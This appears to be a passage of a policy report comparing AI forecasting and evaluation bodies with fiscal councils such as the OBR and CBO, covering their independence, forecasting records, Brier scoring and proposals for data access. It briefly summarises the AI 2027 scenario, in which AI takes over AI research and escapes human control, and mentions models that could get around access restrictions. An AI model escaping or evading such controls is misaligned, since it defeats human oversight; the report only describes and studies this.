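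IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund the work of CAISI and its parent agency. The money would help with recruitment and partnerships, but some of it could come from companies that CAISI tests. The fiscal councils avoid this conflict of interest because they are publicly funded.

The centre tests companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Government agencies that need access to a model don't always get it. Weeks after Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos to selected users in 2026, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still could not use it. IFP says the government knows much less than the industry does, because companies keep much of what they know secret from competitors.

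CAISI, a US government body, mostly does measurement, including tests that compare Chinese models with American ones. The government wants American companies to outcompete Chinese ones, so it has an interest in the results. If CAISI rates a Chinese model poorly, the assessment may be accurate, but a Chinese reader has little reason to trust it.

### The two international panels

The International AI Safety Report brings together published research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments agreed to commission it at the 2023 summit where Sunak announced AISI. The British government chose the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and pays for the secretariat, which AISI hosts. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers have the final say over the text.

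The report is therefore more independent in its content than in its funding. It has no special access to unreleased models. It discusses how AI might develop up to 2030, including scenarios in which progress slows, continues or speeds up, but does not assign them probabilities. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, backed the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second a year later.

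Bengio has warned for several years that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he sits on AISI's advisory board. Critics can therefore describe the report as the work of people who were already worried. But it sets out disagreements among experts at length, and its advisory panel includes people from governments that want faster AI development.

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel produces an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its remit excludes military uses of AI.

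No single government can easily remove the UN panel's members, so they are better protected than the leaders of AISI or CAISI. But the panel has no right to see companies' models or records, and its job is to assess existing research, not to issue forecasts with dates. Although 117 countries voted for the appointments in February 2026, the United States, whose government has the most influence over the companies, voted against them, joined only by Paraguay.

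### Epoch AI and METR

Epoch AI is a non-profit research organisation that tracks the computing power, money and data that go into AI. It also runs its own tests and publishes dated forecasts, such as how large training runs could become by 2030. Its largest funder has been Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gives heavily to AI safety. Epoch mostly tests models once they are available to customers, but sometimes gets early access.

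The best-known dispute over Epoch's independence concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it published in November 2024:

1. OpenAI paid for the problems, but its contract with Epoch did not allow Epoch to reveal this at first.
2. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed the funding the same day.
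3. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems then learned for the first time who had paid for them. It also emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.
4. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that it was holding some back for its own tests.
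5. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it independently and got a score of about 10%.

The lower score does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, it used less computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But the episode shows why the terms of funding matter. Epoch's measurements may have been sound throughout, but many people doubted them because they learned about the funding late.

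Epoch has had other ties to companies. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's 2025 report on what AI might look like in 2030, as Epoch disclosed in the report. That same year, several Epoch researchers left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all kinds of work. The founders had become known partly through Epoch's forecasts, and Mechanize would benefit if investors believed in rapid automation.

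Among the non-profit bodies, METR has the closest access to unreleased models. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, leads it. It relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its assessments, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Hadfield writes that METR and similar groups "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

The companies can set conditions on that access. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it non-public information about the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. By contrast, the Chancellor has no right to approve what the OBR publishes.

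METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, METR found that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR mostly tests existing models, but its researchers extended this trend to forecast that within five years AI could do many software tasks that take people a month.

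### The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from many people instead of making its own. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on what makes forecasters accurate, co-founded it. The institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and experienced forecasters about AI's capabilities, use and effects. They give probabilities in answer to questions with set dates, so anyone can later check how well each group did.

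The institute has no special access to unreleased models, though some of its respondents work for AI companies and may know more than they can say. Like Epoch, it has received much of its funding from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. Moskovitz has said he put his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle so that he would not profit from it. Asking a wide range of people limits the influence of any one funder's views on the result, but the institute still chooses the questions and the panel.

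The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit that relies on private donations. It became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and then escapes human control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements. It is hard to argue that he holds his views for money, but the project's reputation now depends on AI progress being fast and dangerous.

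Of these bodies, the AI Futures Project is the most willing to commit to dates and the least able to see what companies have not published. It also recommends policies, which the OBR is not allowed to do. In June 2025 the blogger titotal argued that the equations behind the project's timeline had little support. The project acknowledged some of the faults and published a new model that December.

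### Which of the fiscal councils' protections do they have?

| Body | Who controls its leadership | Who controls its money | Access to unreleased models | Dated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Ministers | Extensive but voluntary | Not its main work |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | Congress and the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | Not its main work |
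| International AI Safety Report | The British government chose the chair | The British government | None | Possible paths, without probabilities |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, for fixed terms | The UN and its members | None | Not its main work |
| Epoch AI | Its own board | Donors and some clients, including AI companies | Occasional | Yes |
| METR | Its own board | Donors | Negotiated case by case | Some |
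| Forecasting Research Institute | Its own board | Donors | None | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | Its own leaders | Donors | None | Yes |

The UN panel comes closest to the OBR's protection against dismissal. The four non-profit bodies are safe from ministers, but a donor who dislikes their conclusions can stop funding them, and no parliament has to be told. AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, as fiscal councils are, but their ministers can cut that funding as easily as the Treasury can cut the OBR's.

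None of the eight has a legal right to information from AI companies, which is the most serious gap. A forecaster who has to rely on the test results that companies choose to publish may adopt some of the companies' bias, just as outside forecasters without a finance ministry's data adopt some of the ministry's bias. California, New York and Illinois now require developers to publish safety policies and explain how they handle catastrophic risks. Hadfield thinks this still leaves companies "grading their own homework", because they carry out the assessments themselves.

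The two international panels have a partial counterpart to the ban on policy advice, because they describe evidence without telling governments what to do. No government or company has to use any of these bodies' forecasts or explain why it prefers its own, so "comply or explain" has no counterpart in AI. None of these bodies has a legal duty to publish its errors, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys are the easiest to score, because they record a probability for each outcome before anyone knows the answer.

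## How well have independent forecasters predicted fast-moving technology?

Independent forecasters have underestimated the pace of new technology more often than they have overestimated it. American and international energy agencies underestimated shale oil and solar power, and skilled forecasters in a large 2022 tournament underestimated AI. But the same forecasters overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture. Fiscal councils now add a small amount for AI to their growth forecasts. That amount may well be too low, but the economic data cannot yet show it.

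### The US Energy Information Administration

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) produces the US government's energy statistics and forecasts. It belongs to the Department of Energy, but a 1977 law gives its administrator unusual freedom. The administrator can collect and analyse information without anyone's approval, and no other federal official can insist on approving the substance of a forecast before the agency publishes it. The administrator's own position is less protected. The President nominates the administrator, who has no fixed term, and Congress sets the agency's budget.

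The agency's main long-range forecast is the *Annual Energy Outlook*. Its reference case, much like the CBO's baseline, assumes that current laws and regulations stay in place. The agency also publishes retrospective reviews that compare old reference cases with what happened. The reviews record both how often its forecasts were too high or too low on each item and how large the errors were, so readers can judge bias and accuracy separately.

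The agency's forecast of American oil production was one of its largest misses. In its 2010 outlook, it expected crude production to rise from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to a little over 6 million in the late 2020s. Production passed 12 million in 2019. Companies had learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which made the oil in shale rock cheap enough to extract. Changes in the law explain very little of the forecast error.

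The agency also underestimated wind and solar power, but it has a better excuse for that. In a 2016 review of its record, it pointed out that Congress had repeatedly extended tax credits that the reference case had to assume would expire on schedule.

### The International Energy Agency and solar power

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after an oil crisis. Its member governments fund and supervise it, so it has less legal independence than the EIA, but no single government controls its figures. The table below shows the solar capacity in the main scenario of two editions of its *World Energy Outlook*. A gigawatt is roughly the capacity of one large nuclear reactor.

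| Edition | Solar capacity in the main scenario (gigawatts) | Year the scenario reached it | Year the world reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 | 2024 | About the start of 2015 |
| 2017 | About 2,070 | 2040 | 2024 |

By 2024 the world had more than ten times as much solar capacity as the 2010 edition had shown for that year.

The 2017 scenario averages about 74 gigawatts of new solar panels a year until 2040, roughly what countries installed in 2016. In 2023 they installed more than 400 gigawatts. The agency had in effect assumed that a fast-growing market would stop growing.

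A forecaster who expects too few solar panels to be built will also expect them to cost too much, and will then underestimate sales further. Panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time their cumulative production has doubled. Going from 180 to 2,000 gigawatts takes about three and a half doublings, enough to cut the price by more than half at that rate.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one, now called the Stated Policies Scenario, shows where governments' existing and announced policies would lead, and governments later adopted stronger ones. This reply has some merit, because subsidies in Germany and state support in China did a lot to build the solar industry. But policy alone can't explain a scenario in which installations stay near their current level for more than 20 years while panels keep getting cheaper.

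The agency also publishes five-year outlooks for renewable energy, which it does call forecasts. In December 2022 it raised its five-year forecast by almost 30% from the previous year's. Part of that increase came from policies governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine, which supports the agency's defence. In October 2025 it cut its forecast by about 5%, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China.

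The campaign group Greenpeace came closest to predicting the growth of wind and solar power, according to a 2015 review of old projections by the consultants Meister. Greenpeace had an obvious interest in renewable energy and had written its scenarios with a trade body for the industry. It was optimistic about every kind of renewable energy, and it was right about wind and solar, which became cheap. But its scenarios also included far more power stations that use mirrors to concentrate sunlight than anyone built.

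### How to score a probability

Most useful technology forecasts are probabilities, because nobody can be sure when an invention will work. Forecasters usually score them with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

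AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils, in July 2025. In 2022, a group of skilled forecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and a group of experts had given it 8.6%.

| Forecast | Score if AI reaches gold standard | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.023² = 0.001 |
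| 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.086² = 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups scored badly, though the experts did slightly better. A score on one question is weak evidence of skill, because even a good forecaster will sometimes give a 2% chance to something that then happens. The average score over many questions is informative.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. For someone who believes the chance is 10%, reporting 10% gives an expected score of 0.090, reporting 2% to sound confident gives 0.096, and reporting 30% to sound alarmed gives 0.130.

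Squaring removes the direction of the error, so a Brier score measures accuracy and not bias. Measuring bias requires comparing the average probability with how often the events happened. The score is also nearly useless for rare disasters. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, a year without a catastrophe gives them scores of 0.0001 and 0.000001. Even decades without a catastrophe would not show which forecaster was right.

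### The 2022 tournament

The mathematics question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did.

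They underestimated AI on all four tests in the table, which gives the average probability each group had assigned to the result AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold standard | 2.3% | 8.6% |
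| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four questions about AI provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because the same improvement in language models drove all four results. A forecaster who missed that improvement was likely to get all four wrong.

On climate technology, the participants erred the other way and expected too much progress. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

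In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. As a result, their errors were smaller than the superforecasters' on AI but larger on hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was some evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which such rules predict well. In AI, however, the no-change rule would have done very badly.

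The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about distant risks deserve trust, but it found no significant correlation between how well participants predicted the first few years and how worried they were about human extinction by 2100. A good record with capability forecasts is therefore weak support for a long-range risk forecast.

### Later expert panels

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants might since have learned from that surprise. But a later study by the institute suggests that many experts still underestimated the pace of AI progress. It asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most said after 2030. The institute then worked with testers at SecureBio, a non-profit, and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025,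 had already matched such a team.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of 339 experts about AI, with new questions roughly every month. In an early round, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030. It is too early to tell whether that forecast is too high or too low, and many of the panel's other questions also run to 2030 or beyond. Unlike a single tournament, however, a monthly panel records how quickly experts change their minds.

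### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has overestimated the pace of progress. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, it expected AI agents to score 85% on a well-known test of fixing software faults by the middle of that year, but the best models scored about 75% in August. It also expected 65% on a test of operating a computer, which models reached only towards the end of the year.

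In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication, in spring 2027, would take about three years and arrive in spring 2028. The scenario overestimated the speed of progress, but that error is much smaller than giving AI a 2.3% chance of something it then did.

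The project has changed its dates in both directions. The model it published in December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. In spring 2026, after coding agents had improved quickly, its forecasters moved their dates earlier. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes fast, but it makes the project's record harder to judge, because anyone scoring it has to decide which version to count.

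Some of its predictions are also hard to score. In the scenario, the leading laboratory improves its algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 than it would without AI's help. Nobody can observe how fast a laboratory would have progressed without AI, so this prediction is hard to check, although Google DeepMind's October report that it had seen no significant overall acceleration seems to contradict it.

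### Eight months in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, humans could solve every game, and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. It scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

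A forecaster who assumed in March that the score would not change would have been wrong by about 70 percentage points eight months later. Extending the trend would not have helped much either, because the score had stayed near zero. Public forecasters usually publish once or twice a year, and an AI test can go from nearly impossible to largely solved between two editions.

### What the CBO assumes about AI

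The CBO published its first report on AI in December 2024, at the request of the House Budget Committee. The House Budget Committee (2024) called the analysis qualitative and quoted the CBO's view that AI could transform society as the steam engine and electrification had. CBO (2024) described how AI could affect the budget but judged the direction, size and timing of the effects uncertain.

In February 2026, the CBO included AI in its baseline for the first time, assuming it would raise total factor productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Total factor productivity rises when businesses produce more with the same workers, hours and machines. The figure covers nonfarm businesses, about three quarters of the economy. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports that output would be 1% higher in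 2036 with AI than without it, and that the CBO listed this among its key uncertainties.

The boost that CBO (2026) expects from AI is small compared with the other forces in its forecast. In its summary, CBO weighs that gain against slow growth in the labour force. The AEI, a conservative think tank, notes that even with AI included, CBO's growth forecast stayed well below the administration's.

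The economic forecast used information up to 3 December 2025, and a new one is due early in 2027. The office's director, Phillip Swagel, said in October 2026 that the new forecast would incorporate its views on AI and that future growth would be stronger (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). He gave no figure for the increase, but he estimated that growth would have to reach 5–6% a year after inflation to keep debt from rising as a share of GDP, far more than he expected from AI.

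### What the OBR assumes

In its October 2026 outlook, Britain's OBR assumes a slightly larger effect, with AI adding 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. It still forecasts total productivity growth of only 1.1% in 2031, and it left its judgement about underlying total factor productivity unchanged from March.

The OBR had looked further ahead the previous autumn. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR thought AI could add up to 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of that decade. A five-year forecast therefore leaves out most of the possible gain, even if the OBR's estimate is right.

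The OBR has looked for signs of AI in the economy and found them hard to interpret. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses reported using at least one kind of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 1.3% in the previous period. But growth in output per worker also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI has probably had less effect so far, and before the pandemic it had been 5.6% a year in information and communication.

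An error in the productivity forecast would have a large effect on the budget. The OBR calculated in November 2025 that if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher than in its central forecast, borrowing would be about £50 billion lower by 2030–31. If growth were half a point lower, borrowing would be £40 billion higher, which is more than the Chancellor's £15 billion of headroom.

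### Four scenarios for the American budget

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, considered much larger effects. Douglas Elmendorf is the former CBO director. The three economists started from the CBO's projections for the next 30 years and added further growth in total factor productivity, on top of the 0.1 points already there:

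1. AI adds 0.5 points a year, and everyone's income rises in proportion.
2. AI adds 0.5 points a year, but all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of people.
3. The growth and inequality are the same as in the second scenario, but AI also displaces many workers, and the number of people in work ends up 2% lower.
4. AI adds a full point a year, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth.

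In the first scenario, GDP is about 5% higher after ten years and 16% higher after 30. Federal debt reaches 136% of GDP instead of 175%. Even in the fourth scenario, which has the fastest growth, debt rises from 101% of GDP today to about 126%, according to The Center Square, an American news service.

Those savings depend heavily on the assumption that policy stays the same. Of the 39-point reduction in the first scenario, 30 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Existing pensions, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has usually let most other kinds of spending keep pace with GDP, so part of the gain may never appear. Assuming unchanged policy can therefore make a budget forecast too optimistic even if the forecast of AI's effect on growth is right.

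The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. Elmendorf told The Center Square that if he were writing a forecast now, he would "put in a bigger boost" than the CBO's, but added that he didn't think anybody could know the real number.

| Source | Extra growth from AI (percentage points a year) | Measure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, central forecast | 0.1 | Total factor productivity | 2026–36 |
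| OBR, central forecast | 0.2 | Productivity | By the medium term |
| OBR, upper estimate | Up to 0.8 | Productivity | Within ten years |
| Dynan and colleagues, scenarios 1 to 3 | 0.5, plus the CBO's 0.1 | Total factor productivity | 30 years |
| Dynan and colleagues, scenario 4 | 1.0, plus the CBO's 0.1 | Total factor productivity | 30 years |

The measures differ, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the effect in the fourth scenario is about 11 times the CBO's estimate. The range of plausible estimates of AI's effect is several times wider than the 0.3-point cut to forecast productivity growth that disrupted the British budget in 2025.

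### Why a careful forecaster may aim low

Councils try to publish the middle of the range of outcomes. CBO (2026) describes its projections in those words, and the OBR considers results well above and well below its central forecast about equally likely. This works well if the possible surprises are about as large in both directions, which may not be true of AI.

Suppose a council thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, a 30% chance that it will add 0.5 and a 10% chance that it will add 2. The median outcome is 0.1 and the average is 0.41. A council that publishes 0.1 is being honest, and it will be right more often than not. But over many such forecasts its average error would be −0.31 points, so by the usual definition it is biased towards pessimism.

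The consequences of mistakes also give councils a reason to forecast low. If a council predicts a boom that never comes, the government will already have spent the money, whereas if it misses a boom, the government has more money than it expected. Low forecasts are therefore prudent for deciding how much to spend, but not for deciding how soon to prepare for job losses or for AI that can attack computer networks, because a government that expects slow progress will prepare too late.

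The OBR, Britain's fiscal council, admits that its successive forecasts of trend productivity were too optimistic, and it cut its assumption from about 2.2% to 1¼% over ten years. The experience of fiscal councils therefore does not suggest that independence makes forecasters pessimistic in general. The OBR gave too little weight to a recent slowdown in productivity, and the IEA made the same mistake with the recent rapid growth of solar power. Slowness to accept a change in trend fits both records better than pessimism does.

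### Capability is not yet productivity

Rapid progress on tests also does not prove that the CBO's 0.1 points is too low, because firms have to adopt a technology and reorganise their work before it raises output. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effect on total American productivity growth appeared small up to mid-2026. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

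Some economists worry that the CBO has already added too much to its productivity forecast. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (2026), by an economist at CSIS, a Washington think tank, attributes most of the faster growth to companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted which industries' productivity growth had sped up. However, the industry data end in 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI agents.

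CSIS warns that if the whole increase in productivity growth proves temporary, the US government could borrow $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects. By CSIS's own rule of thumb, a 0.1-point change in productivity growth moves ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. The CBO's adjustment for AI is only 0.1 points, so most of the $2.2 trillion depends on other causes of the recent growth.

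Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, takes a middle view. He told Feng (2026), of the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. He still expects annual growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5%, because most firms have barely begun to use the technology. If he is right, the CBO's figure is a poor forecast for the next decade, even though it fits the recent past well.

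### What evidence would settle it

Waiting for the national statistics would take too long. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year differs from its trend by about one percentage point. The standard error of a 16-year average is then 0.25 points (one divided by the square root of 16). A difference of half a point, roughly the gap between the CBO's assumption and the first three scenarios, would therefore take 16 years to reach twice its standard error. Statisticians also keep revising past figures. After the OBR had closed its October forecast to new data, Britain's statistics office changed its estimates of hours worked, which made the country's productivity slowdown after the financial crisis look more like those in similar countries.

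The pattern of a council's revisions would give an earlier sign, because a competent forecaster should revise up about as often as down. If the CBO and the OBR raise their AI assumptions several times in a row, they are probably reacting too slowly, as the IEA did with solar power. The CBO went from no figure to 0.1 points, and Swagel, its director, has already announced, months ahead, that the next change will be upwards. Two changes are too few to establish a pattern, but the current forecast leaves out an increase that the director already expects.

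Frankel and Schreger's comparison with private forecasters would also help explain any underestimate of AI's effect by an independent institution. If banks and research institutes with no budget to protect consistently assume a larger effect and prove more accurate, the institution's caution is the likely cause. If all forecasters assume about the same effect and all are too low, the problem is how economists think about AI, and changing the institution would not fix it.

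Councils could also publish probabilities that others can score within a few years, such as a 30% chance that half of all businesses will use AI by the end of 2027, or a 20% chance that output per hour will grow by more than 2% a year for the next three years. Twenty such forecasts a year would reveal more about a council's bias in five years than one central productivity figure would in 16. A council that publishes only a central estimate of 0.1 points doesn't tell readers whether it considers 1 point almost impossible or merely less likely.

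## What would an independent AI forecasting office need, and what could it do?

An AI forecasting office would most need a legal right to see what AI companies know about their own models. With that right, it could publish capability forecasts that people with opposed interests could check, and estimate how much a proposed rule would slow dangerous AI. Its forecasts of rare catastrophes would still be hard to test. Most of the new AI institutions currently proposed would produce measurements or analysis rather than forecasts with dates.

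### What the current proposals would forecast

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, two years before the CBO, to advise legislators on new technology. It stopped funding the office in 1995, when Newt Gingrich's new Republican majority wanted a smaller government. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, the OTA produced about 750 reports at the request of committee heads, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve them.

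The law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, so Congress could revive the office just by funding it. The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. The GAO, which audits spending for Congress, took on part of the OTA's job in 2019 and now has more than 100 people doing it. A revived OTA would help legislators judge what companies tell them. But the old office mostly explained technologies and compared policies, so a new one would need a different mandate to make forecasts with dates and probabilities.

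Expanding CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would give the government better measurements. IFP wants $84 million a year for it, of which $13.7 million would pay for testing new models and studying how other countries use AI, partly to tell policymakers "what's to come". IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI could add 20 forecasters for $7 million. But the Commerce Secretary could still change the centre's mandate without a vote.

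A government horizon-scanning office would look further ahead, but such offices usually describe possible futures without saying how likely they are. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030 to help officials test their plans. Scenarios help with planning, but nobody can score them without probabilities, so they provide little evidence of whether the people who wrote them are good forecasters.

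In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, the economist Scott Wallsten (2026) proposes a research institution modelled on RAND, the American institute that worked on nuclear strategy after the Second World War. Over about 15 years, RAND and researchers close to it developed ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability, which governments then used to think about nuclear weapons. Wallsten argues that AI policy lacks such a vocabulary, and that even "AI safety" has at least four meanings. The institution's roughly 14 scholars would study how companies and governments compete, whether safety policies restrain anybody and, after an accident, what went wrong. They would also write scenarios for regulators. Because their work would not require access to companies' models, it could add little to a forecast of what the next model will do.

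The Great American AI Act would rely on private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft bill in June 2026. CAISI and other agencies would decide how much risk is acceptable. Licensed verifiers would test the most powerful models against that standard and report to CAISI at least twice a year, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a dangerous product. In the Washington Examiner, Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the scheme, compares it to a crash test. The verifiers would judge existing products, but CAISI could use their results in its forecasts.

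Auditors have a narrower job than a forecasting office would. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor can confirm that a company restricts access to its models without estimating how soon those models will be able to get around the restrictions.

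Wallsten takes RAND as a model, and Hadfield takes the crash test. The Office of Technology Assessment came closest to the position of the Congressional Budget Office, because it worked for both parties inside the legislature. None of these designs has both access to company data and a duty to forecast, the combination that makes the Office for Budget Responsibility useful.

### A right to company data

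METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to what such an office would do. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the question. The team saw test results for unreleased models, employee surveys, and figures on computing power and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

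METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate is rough. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

Even this rough estimate substantially changed a leading public forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the project's model. The project's forecasters now all think that AI will probably become able to replace an AI company's entire research staff in 2027. The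 boldest of them had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

If METR is right, forecasters working from public information missed something important that people inside Anthropic could see. Published statements didn't help much. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

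METR had this access only at Anthropic, and only because Anthropic agreed to it. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant overall acceleration. An office with a right to data from both companies could find out whether their research is moving at different speeds or they are just measuring it differently.

The OBR's right to information covers only government, so the US Energy Information Administration is a better precedent for data from companies. It can require energy companies to answer its surveys, and it publishes totals that keep each company's figures confidential. An AI office could collect data on computing power, test results for unreleased models and the share of research that AI does without help. Companies would also have to volunteer important facts, because the office, like the OBR, would not always know what to ask for.

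Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed part of this. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation that would place outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The evaluators would mainly check safety practices, but a forecaster would benefit from the same access.

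### Questions that somebody can settle

Fiscal councils forecast quantities that a statistics office will later publish. Few such quantities exist for AI, so the office would have to write its own questions and decide in advance who will judge the outcomes. For instance, "superhuman AI researcher" means roughly an AI that a company would fire all its human researchers to keep. No company is likely to test this directly, so someone would have to judge whether an AI meets the definition.

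| Question people argue about | A version that somebody could settle |
|---|---|
| Will AI replace programmers? | Will official statistics show at least 20% fewer software developers in the United States in 2028 than in 2025? |
| Is AI research automating itself? | In December 2027, will at least half of Google DeepMind's code changes need no repeated human guidance? |
| Are freely available models becoming dangerous? | By June 2027, will a model anyone can download match the best closed model of December 2026 on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests? |
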